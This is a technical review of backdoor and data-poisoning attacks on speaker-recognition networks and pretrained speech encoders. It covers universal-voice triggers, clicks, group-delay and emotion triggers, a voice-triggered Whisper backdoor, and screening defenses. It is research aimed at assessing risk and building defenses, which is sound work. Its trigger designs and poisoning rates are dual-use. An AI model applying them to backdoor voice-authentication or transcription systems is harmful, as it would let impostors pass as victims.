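Zhai and colleagues chose a threshold for each network based on its error rates. Guo and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.75 as a success on every network, although cosine scores from different networks are not on a common scale. The open-source toolkit SpeechBrain has a default threshold of 0.25, which Rouhe, Plantinga and colleagues document in *speechbrain.inference.speaker module*, using ECAPA as their example network.

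Other networks give much higher scores. A SpeechBrain user reported in *Using spkrec-xvect-voxceleb For Verification (All Comparisons Scores Are High)* that an x-vector network gave 0.9933 to two recordings of different people and 0.9982 to two of the same person, and accepted both pairs. A threshold of 0.995 would have separated the two pairs, while 0.75 would accept nearly anything. This is one user's experience, but it shows why a similarity of 0.75 can be strong evidence of a match in one network and no evidence in another.

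The published figures show that 0.75 was too low for the poisoned d-vector network. At 15% poisoning, the median similarity between the trigger and the enrolled speakers' utterances was about 1. Suppose, more cautiously, that half of the utterances had a cosine of at least 0.95 to the trigger. Each of them is then within an angle $\theta$ of the trigger, where $\cos\theta = 0.95$, and any two of them are at most $2\theta$ apart. Their cosine with each other is therefore at least

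$$\cos 2\theta = 2 \times 0.95^2 - 1 \approx 0.81$$

At a threshold of 0.75, the system would treat any two of these recordings as the same person. Recordings from two randomly chosen strangers both belong to this half about a quarter of the time, so the system would accept at least a quarter of impostors. The network's EER was 5.67%, so the threshold for that EER must have been well above 0.75. The 100% success rate and the 5.67% EER therefore apply to different thresholds. A developer who chose the threshold from the network's own error rates would use the higher one.

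The trigger might still pass at a threshold that rejects typical impostors, as the earlier geometry showed. If a trigger in the average direction has an average similarity of 0.92 to many speakers, two different speakers have an average similarity of about 0.92², or 0.85. A threshold of 0.90 would accept a typical trigger attempt and reject a typical impostor. A threshold of 0.95 would reject both but still accept genuine users whose recordings scored 0.98.

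The master voices that Marras and colleagues tested passed for about 97% of both men and women at the equal-error threshold, but the rate for men fell to 38% at the strict threshold. MASTERKEY's success rates at these two thresholds would be a much better guide to the risk to a bank than its success rate at 0.75.

A fixed threshold can also understate an attack. On a network where 0.25 is a sensible threshold, a trigger with a similarity of 0.5 to every user would open every account, but it would count as a complete failure in an evaluation with the threshold fixed at 0.75.

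The ECAPA result is odd for a related reason. If the trigger's similarity was above 0.75 for 64.1% of the 310 users, the formula for the closest common vector implies that those 199 people had an average similarity of at least 0.56 to each other, more than twice SpeechBrain's default threshold. Guo and colleagues' copy of ECAPA therefore seems to have separated these speakers much less than the network that the default threshold suits. The 64.1% may be a poor guide to results on other versions of ECAPA.

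When a system compares voices by their cosine, one sound can match every speaker only if the speakers' embeddings are fairly close together. A successful universal-voice attack therefore has to create this crowding or exploit crowding that already exists, so crowding does not rule out a backdoor. The poisoning seems to have created it in the d-vector network. In VGG-M and ECAPA, much of it was there from the start, and guarding the training data would not have kept the trigger out.

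The Outer method avoids the objection about thresholds. Zhao and colleagues describe setting the threshold from the two error rates, as Zhai and colleagues did, and a single recording still passed for more than 80% of users on both datasets. A network can therefore accept one voice for most of its users and still tell those users apart about as well as before. However, Zhao and colleagues changed the loss function to achieve this, and no published result yet shows that an attacker who can only supply recordings could do the same at a threshold a developer would choose.

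## Whether the attack reaches people outside the training data

A trigger tied to speakers in the training data works against a customer who enrols later only if the customer's embedding is close enough to a training speaker's. An attack on customers in general therefore works only if nearly all of them have embeddings that close. Guo and colleagues state this coverage assumption as a conjecture that a trigger that works against most training speakers will probably also work against people outside the training data. Their own tests seem to support it, but the largest test so far is evidence against it.

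### What the assumption requires

Training brings the trigger's embedding $t$ close to the target speaker's centroid $c$, but nothing brings $c$ close to the victim's voiceprint $v$. Write $a$ for the cosine between $t$ and $c$, and $b$ for the cosine between $c$ and $v$. The trigger's similarity to the victim then lies in the range

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; \cos(t,v) \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

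A trigger that the network has learned well might have $a = 0.95$, and a victim who somewhat resembles the target speaker might have $b = 0.60$. These cosines correspond to angles of about 18 and 53 degrees. If the trigger deviates from the target speaker towards the victim, it ends up 35 degrees from the victim, a cosine of 0.82. If it deviates the opposite way, the angle is 71 degrees and the cosine is 0.32. If the two deviations are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

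The attacker can't choose the direction without knowing the victim's voice. In the 192 dimensions of an ECAPA-TDNN embedding, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so most victims outside the training data should get a similarity of about 0.57. Real embeddings don't fill the space evenly, which could widen the spread of similarities.

The table gives the perpendicular case for other values.

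| Trigger's similarity to the target speaker | Victim at 0.40 from target | Victim at 0.60 | Victim at 0.80 | Victim at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

An attack can fail because nobody in the training data sounds enough like the victim, or because the trigger didn't get close enough to the target speaker. A low success rate alone doesn't show which happened.

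### How close the nearest training speaker is

Guo and colleagues first measured how closely outsiders resemble the people in a public dataset. They used a downloaded network to compute embeddings for 923 LibriSpeech speakers, and plotted ten people from outside that set. For each outsider, they found the similarity to the closest public speaker. These similarities averaged about 0.5 with 100 public speakers and above 0.7 with 900.

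A larger dataset can only bring the closest match nearer, so the rise is expected. But an average of just over 0.7 is still below the 0.75 that the same researchers require for a successful attack, and a trigger would usually score lower against the victim than the target speaker does. If the average comes from the same ten people, which seems likely, it is also weak evidence about customers with unusual voices. An attacker who knows that one of 900 speakers resembles the victim would still have to find out which one.

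In their second test, Guo and colleagues counted victims directly. They fine-tuned a network on sets of 100 to 500 TIMIT speakers, with the trigger making up 15% of every speaker's audio, and then enrolled 921 LibriSpeech speakers using three utterances from each. The last column of the table is derived from the earlier formula for the closest common vector, not taken from their paper. The formula implies that if one sound has an average similarity of $s$ to many embeddings, those embeddings have an average similarity of about $s^2$ or more to each other.

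| Speakers in the poisoned set | Users who matched the trigger | Trigger's average similarity to users | Lowest possible average similarity between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 of 921 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 245 of 921 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 862 of 921 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 921 of 921 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 921 of 921 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

With 400 or 500 poisoned speakers, the average pair of users also scored above the 0.75 threshold, so a system with that threshold would have confused many of its users with each other. The paper reports no EER for this test. Guo and colleagues take the result as confirmation that more training speakers mean better coverage, but the trigger seems to have reached everyone because the users' embeddings were crowded together, not because the poisoned set contained somebody similar to each of them.

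A larger poisoned set also contained more trigger audio and may have led to more training steps, so the number of speakers wasn't the only thing that changed. The test results don't include the network before fine-tuning. The counts also depend heavily on the threshold. With 100 speakers, the median similarity was 0.69, so lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.69 would have raised the count from 201 to about 460.

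### A test with 5,994 speakers

Fortier and colleagues, who presented their study at an IEEE workshop in December 2025, worked on a much larger scale, training ECAPA-TDNN on the 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2's development set. Their triggers were the clicks of everyday objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice, about as loud as the average speech in the training set. For each click, they picked a group of speakers, added the click to 20% of the group's segments and relabeled those segments as one target speaker. They did not change the target speaker's own recordings.

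They began with identification. A clean network named the right speaker for 92.17% of test recordings.

| Target speakers, each with their own click | Average attack success rate | Least and most successful click | Accuracy on clean recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.49% | | 92.14% |
| 5 | 83.72% | 79.34% to 90.34% | 92.08% |
| 10 | 72.29% | 53.75% to 93.82% | 91.96% |
| 20 | 75.40% | 53.16% to 93.32% | 91.56% |
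| 50 | 65.98% | 50.33% to 93.20% | 91.05% |

The clicks differ so much that the 97.49% for a single target may partly reflect a good choice of click. The test with 50 targets also used groups of 100 speakers instead of 250, so each click had fewer examples. When a click failed, the network almost never confused it with another click. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a network with many triggers to learn may treat the weaker ones as noise, but they didn't test this.

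The click's volume had only a moderate effect. For another network with 20 targets, trained on clicks with half to twice the energy of the speech, the average success rate was 69.80% for the quietest clicks and 77.78% for the loudest.

They also tried using the same click for all 20 targets, and the success rate fell from 75.40% to 5.08%. The network still responded to the click, since it output one of the other 19 targets in 94.71% of cases. It had learned to associate the click with the 20 targets as a group, but the click didn't indicate which one, so the output was correct about one time in 20. This fits the earlier analysis of contradictory labels.

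Fortier and colleagues didn't test the shared click on verification. It would probably do badly there, because if 20 speakers have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each other, no single sound can have a similarity above 0.38 with all of them.

### From target speakers to victims

For verification, Fortier and colleagues enrolled 1,211 people from VoxCeleb1. In the first experiment, they reused the network with 20 targets, chosen by position in the speaker list. For each target, they took the most similar enrolled person as the victim. The cosine similarity between target and victim ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and the attack success rate was mostly below 20%.

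In the second experiment, the researchers looked for the enrolled people most likely to be vulnerable. They found the closest training speaker for each of the 1,211 enrolled people, kept the 20 closest pairs, and trained a new network with clicks tied to the training speakers in those pairs. The cosine similarities now ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for several pairs above 0.80, but failed for others despite their high similarity.

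Neither attack made the system much less accurate. On the original VoxCeleb1 test, the EER was 2.38% for the clean network, 2.61% in the first experiment and 2.55% in the second. On the two larger VoxCeleb1 tests, the EER also rose by less than 0.3 percentage points. A developer would probably attribute a difference that small to chance.

The 20 victims in the second experiment are the most exposed 1.7% of those enrolled. Most people's closest match was between 0.50 and 0.70, and Fortier and colleagues conclude that the attack would have limited effect in realistic conditions. Even the first experiment favors the attacker, because it paired each click with the best victim out of 1,211.

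The pair at 0.98 is odd because the average embeddings of two different people would rarely be so close. One person may appear in both datasets under different names, although the published speaker lists don't overlap. If so, this victim was in the training data. Even if they are two people, the target speaker could probably have passed as the victim without the backdoor, and the click would only have let everyone else do the same.

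### Why most of the clicks failed

Fortier and colleagues attribute the failures in the first experiment to low similarity between target and victim, but their error rates suggest another cause. At the EER threshold, the poisoned network accepted about 2.6% of impostors, so a typical training speaker should have passed as about 30 of the 1,211 enrolled people. The victim in each pair was the enrolled person most similar to the target. The click was mostly rejected even though the target's own voice would very likely have been accepted as the victim's.

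If this is right, the click moved an impostor's recording only part of the way to the target speaker, which an identification test would not reveal. For example, a recording with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the target counts as a success in identification if no other speaker reaches 0.5. In verification with a threshold of 0.35, the same recording would fail against a victim whose similarity to the target is 0.60, because its similarity to that victim would be only about 0.30. Against a victim at 0.80, its similarity would be about 0.40 and it would pass. Fortier and colleagues found much the same pattern, with frequent success above 0.80 and little below.

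The paper doesn't give the click's similarity to the target speaker or the threshold as a cosine, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If the training data lacked similar speakers, the attacker would need a bigger dataset, but if the click was too weak, a longer or more distinctive trigger might reach many more people with the same dataset. The click lasts 0.22 seconds, which leaves nearly all of the impostor's own speech in the recording.

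### The clustering attack on small and large datasets

The clustering attack's reported failure on VoxCeleb2 is hard to interpret because Fortier and colleagues do not give the success rate, network, number of groups or poisoning rate for that test.

Li, Yan and colleagues, who invented the attack, later used its tones as a watermark in *CBW* (2025). The owner of a dataset adds the tones before publishing it, then plays them to a company's system to find out whether the company trained on the data without permission. They tested an LSTM network and two modern ones, ECAPA-TDNN and CAM++, on 500 speakers from each of two datasets. As in the original study, they used 20 groups and poisoned 15% of the data, but the tones were louder.

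| Network | Success, TIMIT | EER, clean and poisoned | Success, LibriSpeech | EER, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 80.7% | 4.6%, 6.4% | 96.8% | 6.3%, 8.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 58.7% | 2.8%, 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.1%, 6.9% |
| CAM++ | 55.3% | 4.3%, 7.1% | 57.6% | 6.7%, 7.2% |

ECAPA-TDNN is thus vulnerable when the dataset is small, so the choice of network alone doesn't explain a failure on VoxCeleb2. The attacker also doesn't need to know which network the developer will use. Groups that Li and colleagues formed with the LSTM worked almost as well against ECAPA-TDNN (58.3%) as groups formed with ECAPA-TDNN itself. However, the attack harms normal performance more than Li and colleagues report. They say EER rose by less than two percentage points, but three of the six increases were 2.7 or 2.8 points, and on TIMIT the EER of ECAPA-TDNN nearly doubled.

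The study also gives evidence on whether 20 tones do better than 20 strangers speaking in their own voices, which the original experiments left open. To prove that somebody used a dataset, Li and colleagues compare the best score among the tones with the best score among an equal number of unenrolled strangers. With ECAPA-TDNN on TIMIT, the best tone's score exceeded 1.2 times the best stranger's by an average of 0.32. It was also more common for at least one tone to pass than for at least one stranger to pass. That difference was statistically significant, but the paper does not report its size.

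Geometry may explain the tones' advantage. If 28 speakers in a group all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to one another, a tone at the centre of the group has a similarity of 0.72 to each of them. A well-placed tone is therefore a better impostor than any real member of the group. Li and colleagues also found that attack success generally rose as they increased the number of groups from 5 to 30, as one would expect if smaller groups leave fewer people far from every tone.

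None of this shows that the attack would work with 5,994 speakers. With 20 groups, each tone would have to work for about 300 people. Given the earlier geometry, group size itself hardly matters, and more speakers from the same population needn't make the groups much looser. But VoxCeleb2 has speakers of many languages, recorded in many different places, and a network trained on so many people may learn to keep them further apart. If the average cosine within a group were 0.2, a tone could have a similarity of at most about 0.45 to the group's members.

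Noise may be another reason, since the original tones were very quiet and the background sounds in YouTube videos could easily mask them. Fortier and colleagues also add noise and simulated echoes during training, though they don't say whether they did so when they tried the clustering attack. Even small changes to training can weaken the attack considerably. When Li and colleagues varied the volume of the training audio by at most half a decibel, the success rate on CAM++ fell from 55.3% to 20.6%, though the rate on ECAPA-TDNN hardly changed. Hiding random parts of the spectrum lowered the success rate by only a few points on any network.

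There appears to be no published replication on thousands of speakers. The later test by Wang and colleagues used TIMIT, and the more recent *GDBack* attacks only speaker identification.

### Explaining the disagreement

Guo and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about outsiders, but their experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Guo and colleagues | Fortier and colleagues |
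|---|---|---|
| Network | six downloaded networks, including ECAPA | ECAPA-TDNN |
| Threshold | cosine of 0.75 | set at the EER |
| Training | fine-tuning on a small poisoned set | training on all of VoxCeleb2's development set |
| Speakers whose audio contains a given trigger | all of them in the main tests | 250 of 5,994 |
| Share of training audio with a given trigger | 15% | about 0.8% |
| Prior knowledge of victims | none | embeddings of everyone enrolled |

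The fixed threshold, which is too lenient for some networks, probably explains part of the gap. The choice of network explains little, since attacks on ECAPA have succeeded elsewhere, although Guo and colleagues' copy of ECAPA already accepted their trigger as most users before any poisoning. Knowledge of the victims can't explain the gap, because the side with the worse results had that advantage.

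The most likely explanation is how each attack plants its trigger. When one sound appears under every speaker's label and fills 15% of a short fine-tuning run, it can shift the embeddings of all speakers, including those who enrol later. A click that appears under one label in 0.8% of the audio leaves the embeddings mostly unchanged, so it can only reach people who already resemble the target. If so, the results don't conflict, because Fortier and colleagues tested the coverage assumption, while Guo and colleagues largely avoided depending on it but crowded the users together as a result.

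Researchers could settle the matter by training ECAPA-TDNN on nested subsets of VoxCeleb2, from 500 speakers up to all 5,994, and running the clustering attack on each. One series would use 20 groups and another would use one group for every 25 speakers, with the same enrolled users in both. They would set the threshold from clean recordings, once at the EER and once where the system accepts one impostor in 1,000. If success fell with 20 groups as the training set grew but stayed steady when the number of groups rose to 240, the 20 groups had become too broad, and the attacker could still reach outsiders but would need far more attempts. To test the other half of the explanation, researchers could fine-tune the same network on the poisoned set of Guo and colleagues, with and without the trigger, and measure how much closer together the users' embeddings end up.

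As an easier test, Fortier and colleagues could play clean recordings of their 20 preset target speakers to the network they have already trained, and count how often each passes as the chosen victim. If the target speakers fail as often as the clicks did, the training data lacked anyone close enough to the victims. If they pass, the clicks caused the failures, and a better trigger could make the attack considerably more dangerous than it appears from the published figures.

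## Kinds of trigger sound and the evidence from speaker identification

Fortier and colleagues used short clicks, but some triggers alter the whole recording, and networks often learn these triggers very well. Most of the evidence comes from speaker identification, though, even where papers call the task "speaker recognition". *DRL-CLBA* labels one of its tests speaker verification, but the network in that test picks one of 50 speakers from its training data.

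Some of these findings carry over to verification. ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector networks are used for both tasks, so if one of them can learn to detect a change in the sound for identification, the same change can probably move its embeddings in verification. The change is also equally noticeable to a listener in either task.

The success rates in speaker identification, often above 95%, don't carry over to verification, because a triggered recording can resemble the target speaker more than it resembles anyone else on the network's list and still score below a victim's threshold. Fortier and colleagues' clicks, for instance, succeeded far more often in identification than against most verification victims.

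*Pmeta-TLA* (2026) divides speech triggers into perturbations, which add something to the recording, and changes to a component of the speech, such as its pitch, timbre, prosody (melody and rhythm) or content. The categories below are narrower and are based on what the attacker changes.

### Added sounds and the 8 kHz limit

Tones, clicks and background noises are the easiest triggers to understand, because they predict the attacker's label just as the added pixel does in BadNets. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* reports success rates near 100% with everyday sounds after poisoning 5% of the training samples. Such a backdoor also responds when the sound occurs by chance, which makes it more harmful. An impersonator might not want these accidental activations, though, because unexplained errors could lead the developer to the backdoor.

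Listeners cannot hear an ultrasonic trigger. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) added a 21 kHz tone to recordings from the Speech Commands dataset and trained networks to recognise the spoken word. Poisoning less than 1% of the training recordings was enough for a 100% attack success rate, although an LSTM was harder to backdoor than two convolutional networks. The tone also triggered the backdoor when a laptop played it aloud to an Android phone running a poisoned model.

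The attack depends on an unusually high sampling rate. Digital audio can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate, so a 21 kHz tone needs more than 42,000 samples per second. Speaker networks usually take audio at 16,000 samples per second, which can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz. Proper conversion to that rate removes the tone before training starts, while conversion without the usual filter would turn it into an audible 5 kHz tone.

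Koffas and colleagues converted the Speech Commands recordings from 16,000 samples per second to 44,100 because the original rate was too low to represent the trigger. Conversion doesn't restore the missing high frequencies, so the trigger was almost the only sound above 8 kHz, which must have made it very easy to learn. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that speech systems don't normally use such a high rate, though some public services accept it.

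### Timing, padding and loudness

An attacker can also slow the speech, insert short padding or make the volume rise and fall in a set pattern. These changes affect every recording the same way, whoever is talking, and they appear in the frames the network processes.

*GDBack* compares several such triggers with its own trigger under the same conditions. The researchers chose 251 speakers from each of two datasets, altered 5% of all training recordings and relabeled them as one target speaker. They trained the networks ECAPA-TDNN, x-vector and RawNet3, the last of which reads the waveform directly. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three networks. The last column gives a quality score out of 5 from UTMOS, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech, and clean speech scores 4.08.

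| What the attacker changes | Success, LibriSpeech | Success, VoxCeleb1 | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitch, with a short sound added | 99.97–100% | 99.8–99.97% | 1.29 |
| speed | 92.6–99.9% | 96.0–99.7% | 3.53 |
| loudness | 61.3–97.8% | 81.6–91.7% | 3.64 |
| phase, set to a fixed value in some low frequencies | 91.3–99.1% | 65.3–95.8% | 3.92 |
| phase, copied from other speech in high frequencies | 73.9–87.7% | 59.4–95.7% | 3.98 |
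| padding of 37.5 milliseconds | 25.6–83.0% | 64.1–76.2% | 3.99 |
| group delay | 94.9–99.7% | 94.7–97.8% | 4.03 |

The pitch trigger works almost every time but ruins the sound, so a buyer who listened to a few poisoned files would notice it. Padding is hard to hear but the hardest to learn, perhaps because it fills only about 1% of a three-second training segment. The group-delay attack's developers chose the settings for these rival triggers, and longer padding might have done better.

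The quality scores should also be read with some caution, because no person listened to the recordings, and a program that predicts how pleasant speech sounds doesn't measure whether a listener would suspect tampering. Slowed speech scores worse than padded speech, but someone who had never heard the original might just think the person talks slowly.

### Phase and group delay

A sound consists of many frequencies, each with a strength and a phase, which is its position within its cycle. Changing the phases while keeping the strengths shifts parts of the sound slightly in time. If a filter adds a phase $\phi(\omega)$ at frequency $\omega$, it delays a short burst of sound around that frequency by the group delay

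$$\tau(\omega) = -\frac{d\phi(\omega)}{d\omega}$$

The attack in *GDBack* runs every poisoned recording through the same filter, which delays sounds near 4,000 hertz without changing the strength of any frequency. The published settings imply a delay of about 12 milliseconds at 4,000 hertz, 2.7 milliseconds at 3,500 and 0.3 at 2,000. A listener would probably not notice such a short delay in such a narrow band. Transcription software made only slightly more errors on the altered speech (6.73% of words) than on the original (6.48%).

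ECAPA-TDNN can learn this trigger even though its input gives the strength of each frequency band without the phase. The input is a series of short frames, typically 10 milliseconds apart, so a delay of 12 milliseconds moves the energy near 4,000 hertz about one frame later than the rest of the speech. The network can learn to recognise this mismatch.

An experiment on 1,000 recordings supports the idea that the delay activates the backdoor. When only the filter's effect on phase was applied, ECAPA-TDNN identified the speaker as the target 99.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% when only its effect on strength was applied. Undoing the delay reduced the rate to 0.1%. The pattern the network had learned was also very specific, since moving the filter's centre from 4,000 to 3,500 hertz reduced the success rate from 98.7% to 0.9%.

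This is good evidence that a speaker network can learn a trigger that people can hardly hear, but it doesn't show that the trigger would let an attacker pass for a customer who enrolled later. All the poisoned recordings carried one speaker's label, so in verification the backdoor would probably have the same limits as Fortier and colleagues' clicks. A trigger that fills the whole utterance might still come closer to the target speaker than a click does.

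### Emotion

Anger or sadness changes a speaker's pitch, loudness, speed and pauses at once. These changes are large, and a network trained to tell voices apart already measures most of them. *EmoBack* (Schoof, Conti and colleagues, 2024) used emotions as triggers for closed-set identification, with ResNet, x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN networks and datasets of 10 or 24 speakers. Poisoning 5% or 10% of the dataset gave attack success rates of up to 98.9%, and accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 86.4% or higher.

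The attack relabeled real emotional recordings instead of altering any audio, so there is no artificial sound to find. An attacker could also activate the backdoor live by speaking sadly, without any equipment.

However, the way they prepared the data made the task easier. They removed the target speaker's own recordings in the chosen emotion, then deleted other speakers' recordings in that emotion until it made up the intended share of the dataset. This seems to have left the network with few or no correctly labeled examples of the emotion. An attacker who supplied only part of a large dataset couldn't delete the recordings that came from other sources.

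Sad and neutral speech worked best as triggers. A neutral trigger would be hard to hide, because the system would identify most people who spoke normally as the target speaker. Schoof and colleagues describe their clean test set as containing only inputs without the trigger. If that set left out neutral speech, accuracy on it wouldn't reveal the problem.

### The voice as a trigger

Some attackers use one person's voice as the trigger by converting a share of the training recordings into that voice. In speaker identification, this hardly differs from mislabeling recordings. The network learns which voices go with which label, and the converted recordings train it to associate a second voice with the target speaker.

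*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) shows that a natural voice can also trigger a backdoor in transcription models, which normally learn to ignore who is talking. The researchers first trained each model to tell 251 LibriSpeech speakers apart, then fine-tuned it to write "I am hacked" whenever the actress Judi Dench spoke. The training audio of her voice consisted of two minutes of real speech from VoxCeleb2 and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning program. This attack has no poisoning rate comparable to the others, because the attacker runs the fine-tuning and can repeat the poisoned recordings at will.

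Whisper-medium gave the false transcript for 90.2% of new recordings of Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other VoxCeleb2 speakers. The rate for Dench had a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points across three training runs. Parakeet, another transcription model, gave the false transcript for 97.0% of the Dench recordings and none of the other speakers' recordings.

The recordings came from different sessions than the training audio, which makes the result useful for verification. Zhao and colleagues tested their universal-voice attack only with utterances from training, which left open whether the attacker could say something new. The result for Whisper suggests that saying something new wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since a speaker network doesn't need the preliminary training in telling voices apart. But Krčo and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, had full control of fine-tuning,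 which someone who only supplies recordings doesn't have. Their trigger also doesn't have to match anyone else's voiceprint.

### What processing and playback remove

Random cropping is mostly a problem for short triggers. Schoof and colleagues trained on three-second pieces, which can easily miss a click or a stretch of padding in a longer recording, but emotion, speaking speed and voice are present in every piece.

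Lossy compression discards details that listeners are unlikely to hear, and quiet triggers depend on such details. A faint tone hidden in an uploaded video would have to survive the video site's compression. But compression applies to clean and poisoned recordings alike, so an attacker can still later use a trigger that survives compression in training. Voice is the hardest trigger to remove because a speaker system must preserve the differences between voices to work.

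*GDBack* tested the group-delay trigger by playing 200 triggered recordings per network on a smartphone and recording them on a computer a metre away. The success rate fell from 100% to 96.5% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 96% to 78% for RawNet3, while x-vector stayed at about 99%. The attacker in this test plays altered speech, so the recording has to pass any check for replayed audio.

The success rate for ECAPA-TDNN was still 98.9% after a filter removed most of the sound above 3,400 hertz, roughly as a phone line does. This is surprising because the trigger is centred on 4,000 hertz. The result is hard to interpret because the same filter cut the network's accuracy on clean speech from 98.9% to 13.6%, and the paper doesn't report which speakers the network chose instead. If the network assigned most filtered recordings to the target speaker even without the trigger, the trigger contributed little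 to the success rate.

RawNet3 gives better evidence because, after filtering, it still identified 94.1% of clean recordings correctly and the trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time. Enough of the delay must have survived the filter, either below 3,400 hertz or in higher frequencies that the filter only weakened. A verification test over a real phone line would also need to measure, as a control, how often filtered speech passes without the trigger.

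### Clean-label attacks on speaker tasks

Nearly all the attacks above rely on false labels, but *DRL-CLBA* keeps every label correct. The attacker hides a tone in other people's speech and notes the features that a network computes from the result. They then slightly alter the target speaker's recordings until these produce similar features. A model trained on the altered recordings learns to link those features to the target speaker, so it later labels speech containing the hidden tone as that speaker's.

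The researchers tested this attack on 50 Mandarin speakers from AISHELL-3 and 50 speakers from VoxCeleb1, with a poisoning rate of 0.8%. Success rates across four networks ranged from 85.7% to 92.1%. A simpler clean-label attack with a single-frequency tone reached only 26% to 68%, so the optimisation improves the success rate. The paper's text gives an average of 87.45% for VoxCeleb1, but the individual results average 89.9%.

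It isn't clear what the 0.8% is a share of. The VoxCeleb1 set has 18,354 recordings, or about 367 per speaker. If the rate applies to the whole training set, the attacker altered up to 147 recordings, all from one person, which is about 40% of an average speaker's total. If it applies only to the target speaker's recordings, the attacker altered only about three.

This method doesn't help against a verification victim who isn't in the training data, because there are no recordings of the victim to alter. It could make a link to a training speaker harder to spot, but the victim would still have to resemble that speaker. The clustering attack already leaves labels correct without this optimisation.

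### Backdoors in pre-trained speech encoders

Many developers build on a speech encoder, a large network that someone else has trained on unlabeled speech. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, planted backdoors in two of these, HuBERT and WavLM. They trained the finished encoders further on about 115 hours of other speech and needed none of the original training data. Afterward, any recording with a siren in it produced nearly the same internal features, whatever else it contained, while clean speech kept its usual features.

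They tested nine tasks, including verification, identification and working out who speaks when in a conversation. The table shows the first two for HuBERT.

| Encoder | Verification EER, clean audio | Verification EER, with siren | Identification accuracy, clean audio | Identification accuracy, with siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5.8% | 6.1% | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| backdoored | 5.5% | 31.3% | 76.9% | 0.7% |

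The siren badly disrupts both tasks, and the first row shows that its noise alone does not cause the disruption. Using a flute, an oboe or a dog's bark as the trigger raised the verification EER to between 15.6% and 19.1%.

Yun and colleagues aimed only to make the tasks fail, and a higher EER doesn't mean that an impostor can pass as a chosen victim. They added the siren to all test recordings, apparently on both sides of each comparison. A real customer would normally have enrolled without a siren. Playing one at verification would replace much of the information about the speaker with features that are the same for everyone, so the system would probably reject the caller unless those features happened to produce an embedding close to the victim's voiceprint. The limit on how many people one embedding can match applies here too.

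The backdoor survived the training that adapted the encoder to each task. This is less impressive for speaker tasks, because developers usually train only a small network on top of the encoder and leave the poisoned weights unchanged. Transcription was a harder test because developers commonly retrain the whole encoder for it. After 25,000 updates on 10 hours of labeled speech, the siren still caused errors in 98.4% of words. After 80,000 updates on at least 80 hours, the error rate with the siren fell below 20%, not far above the original encoder's 14.4%. Yun and colleagues didn't try this longer training on speaker verification.

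## Screening audio before training and testing a finished model

A developer who buys speech data can check it for poisoned recordings before training. This works best when the trigger is a separate recording, because the same sound appears under many speakers' names. A faint change to genuine speech is much harder to find. Someone who buys a finished model has no recordings to search, so they can only study how the model responds to test sounds.

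### Clustering the training recordings

Activation clustering is a screening method from image classification. The defender runs every training sample through a network and records the activations, the numbers that one of the last layers produces. The defender then uses a method such as k-means to split each label's samples into two groups by their activations. Samples that carry a trigger often form a small separate group because the network labels them based on different features.

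Guo and colleagues tried this on the clustering attack and on their own attack, MASTERKEY. The table gives the share of poisoned recordings that the method found.

| Poisoning rate | Clustering attack | MASTERKEY |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 28% |
| 10% | 100% | 22% |
| 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 2% | 100% | 8% |

The tones were easy to find because an untampered network places them all together, away from the speakers' voices. MASTERKEY's trigger is a synthetic voice at the average of the speakers, so real voices surround it.

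Guo and colleagues don't report how many clean recordings the method flagged, so both columns are hard to judge. Discarding a random 28% of the dataset, for example, would also remove about 28% of the poison. The 100% figure probably applies only to recordings that contain nothing but a tone, which they seem to have used in the clustering attack. A tone added to speech at 45 decibels below the speech's peak should hardly change the embedding from an untampered network, so the recording would stay grouped with the speaker's other recordings.

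The 28% is surprisingly low if each speaker's recordings were clustered separately. At a poisoning rate of 15%, a speaker with 50 genuine utterances has seven or eight copies of the trigger. An untampered network gives these copies nearly identical embeddings that are clearly different from the speaker's, so k-means should separate them easily. Separating them would be much harder if the whole dataset were clustered at once, because they would be one small clump among many speakers. Guo and colleagues may have clustered the data this way, since the plot they use to explain the failure shows all the speakers together. A developer who clusters each speaker's recordings separately might do better.

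### Removing recordings close to the average

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose computing the average embedding of the $n$ recordings in the dataset,

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

and removing every recording whose embedding is close to $a$. They tested this on 2,500 utterances from 50 speakers, to which they added 50 copies of the trigger. With a distance threshold of 0.1, the screen removed all 50 copies and none of the genuine utterances.

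This worked so well because the real voices are far from the average of all the speakers, while the trigger can be within a few degrees of it. If 50 speakers have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, each speaker's centroid has a cosine of about 0.56 to the average, which is an angle of 56 degrees. In a network that places speakers closer together, with a cosine of 0.8 between any two, the angle shrinks to about 26 degrees and the screen might start removing genuine speech.

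The defender also needs a network that nobody has tampered with. Guo and colleagues used a pre-trained network they knew was clean, but a developer who got both the data and the starting network from the same supplier couldn't be sure of that. The screen would also be less precise if the defender's network differed from the one the attacker used to design the trigger, because the synthetic voice would then land further from the average. Fifty speakers is also a small sample, and among thousands, some real people will have voices close to the average.

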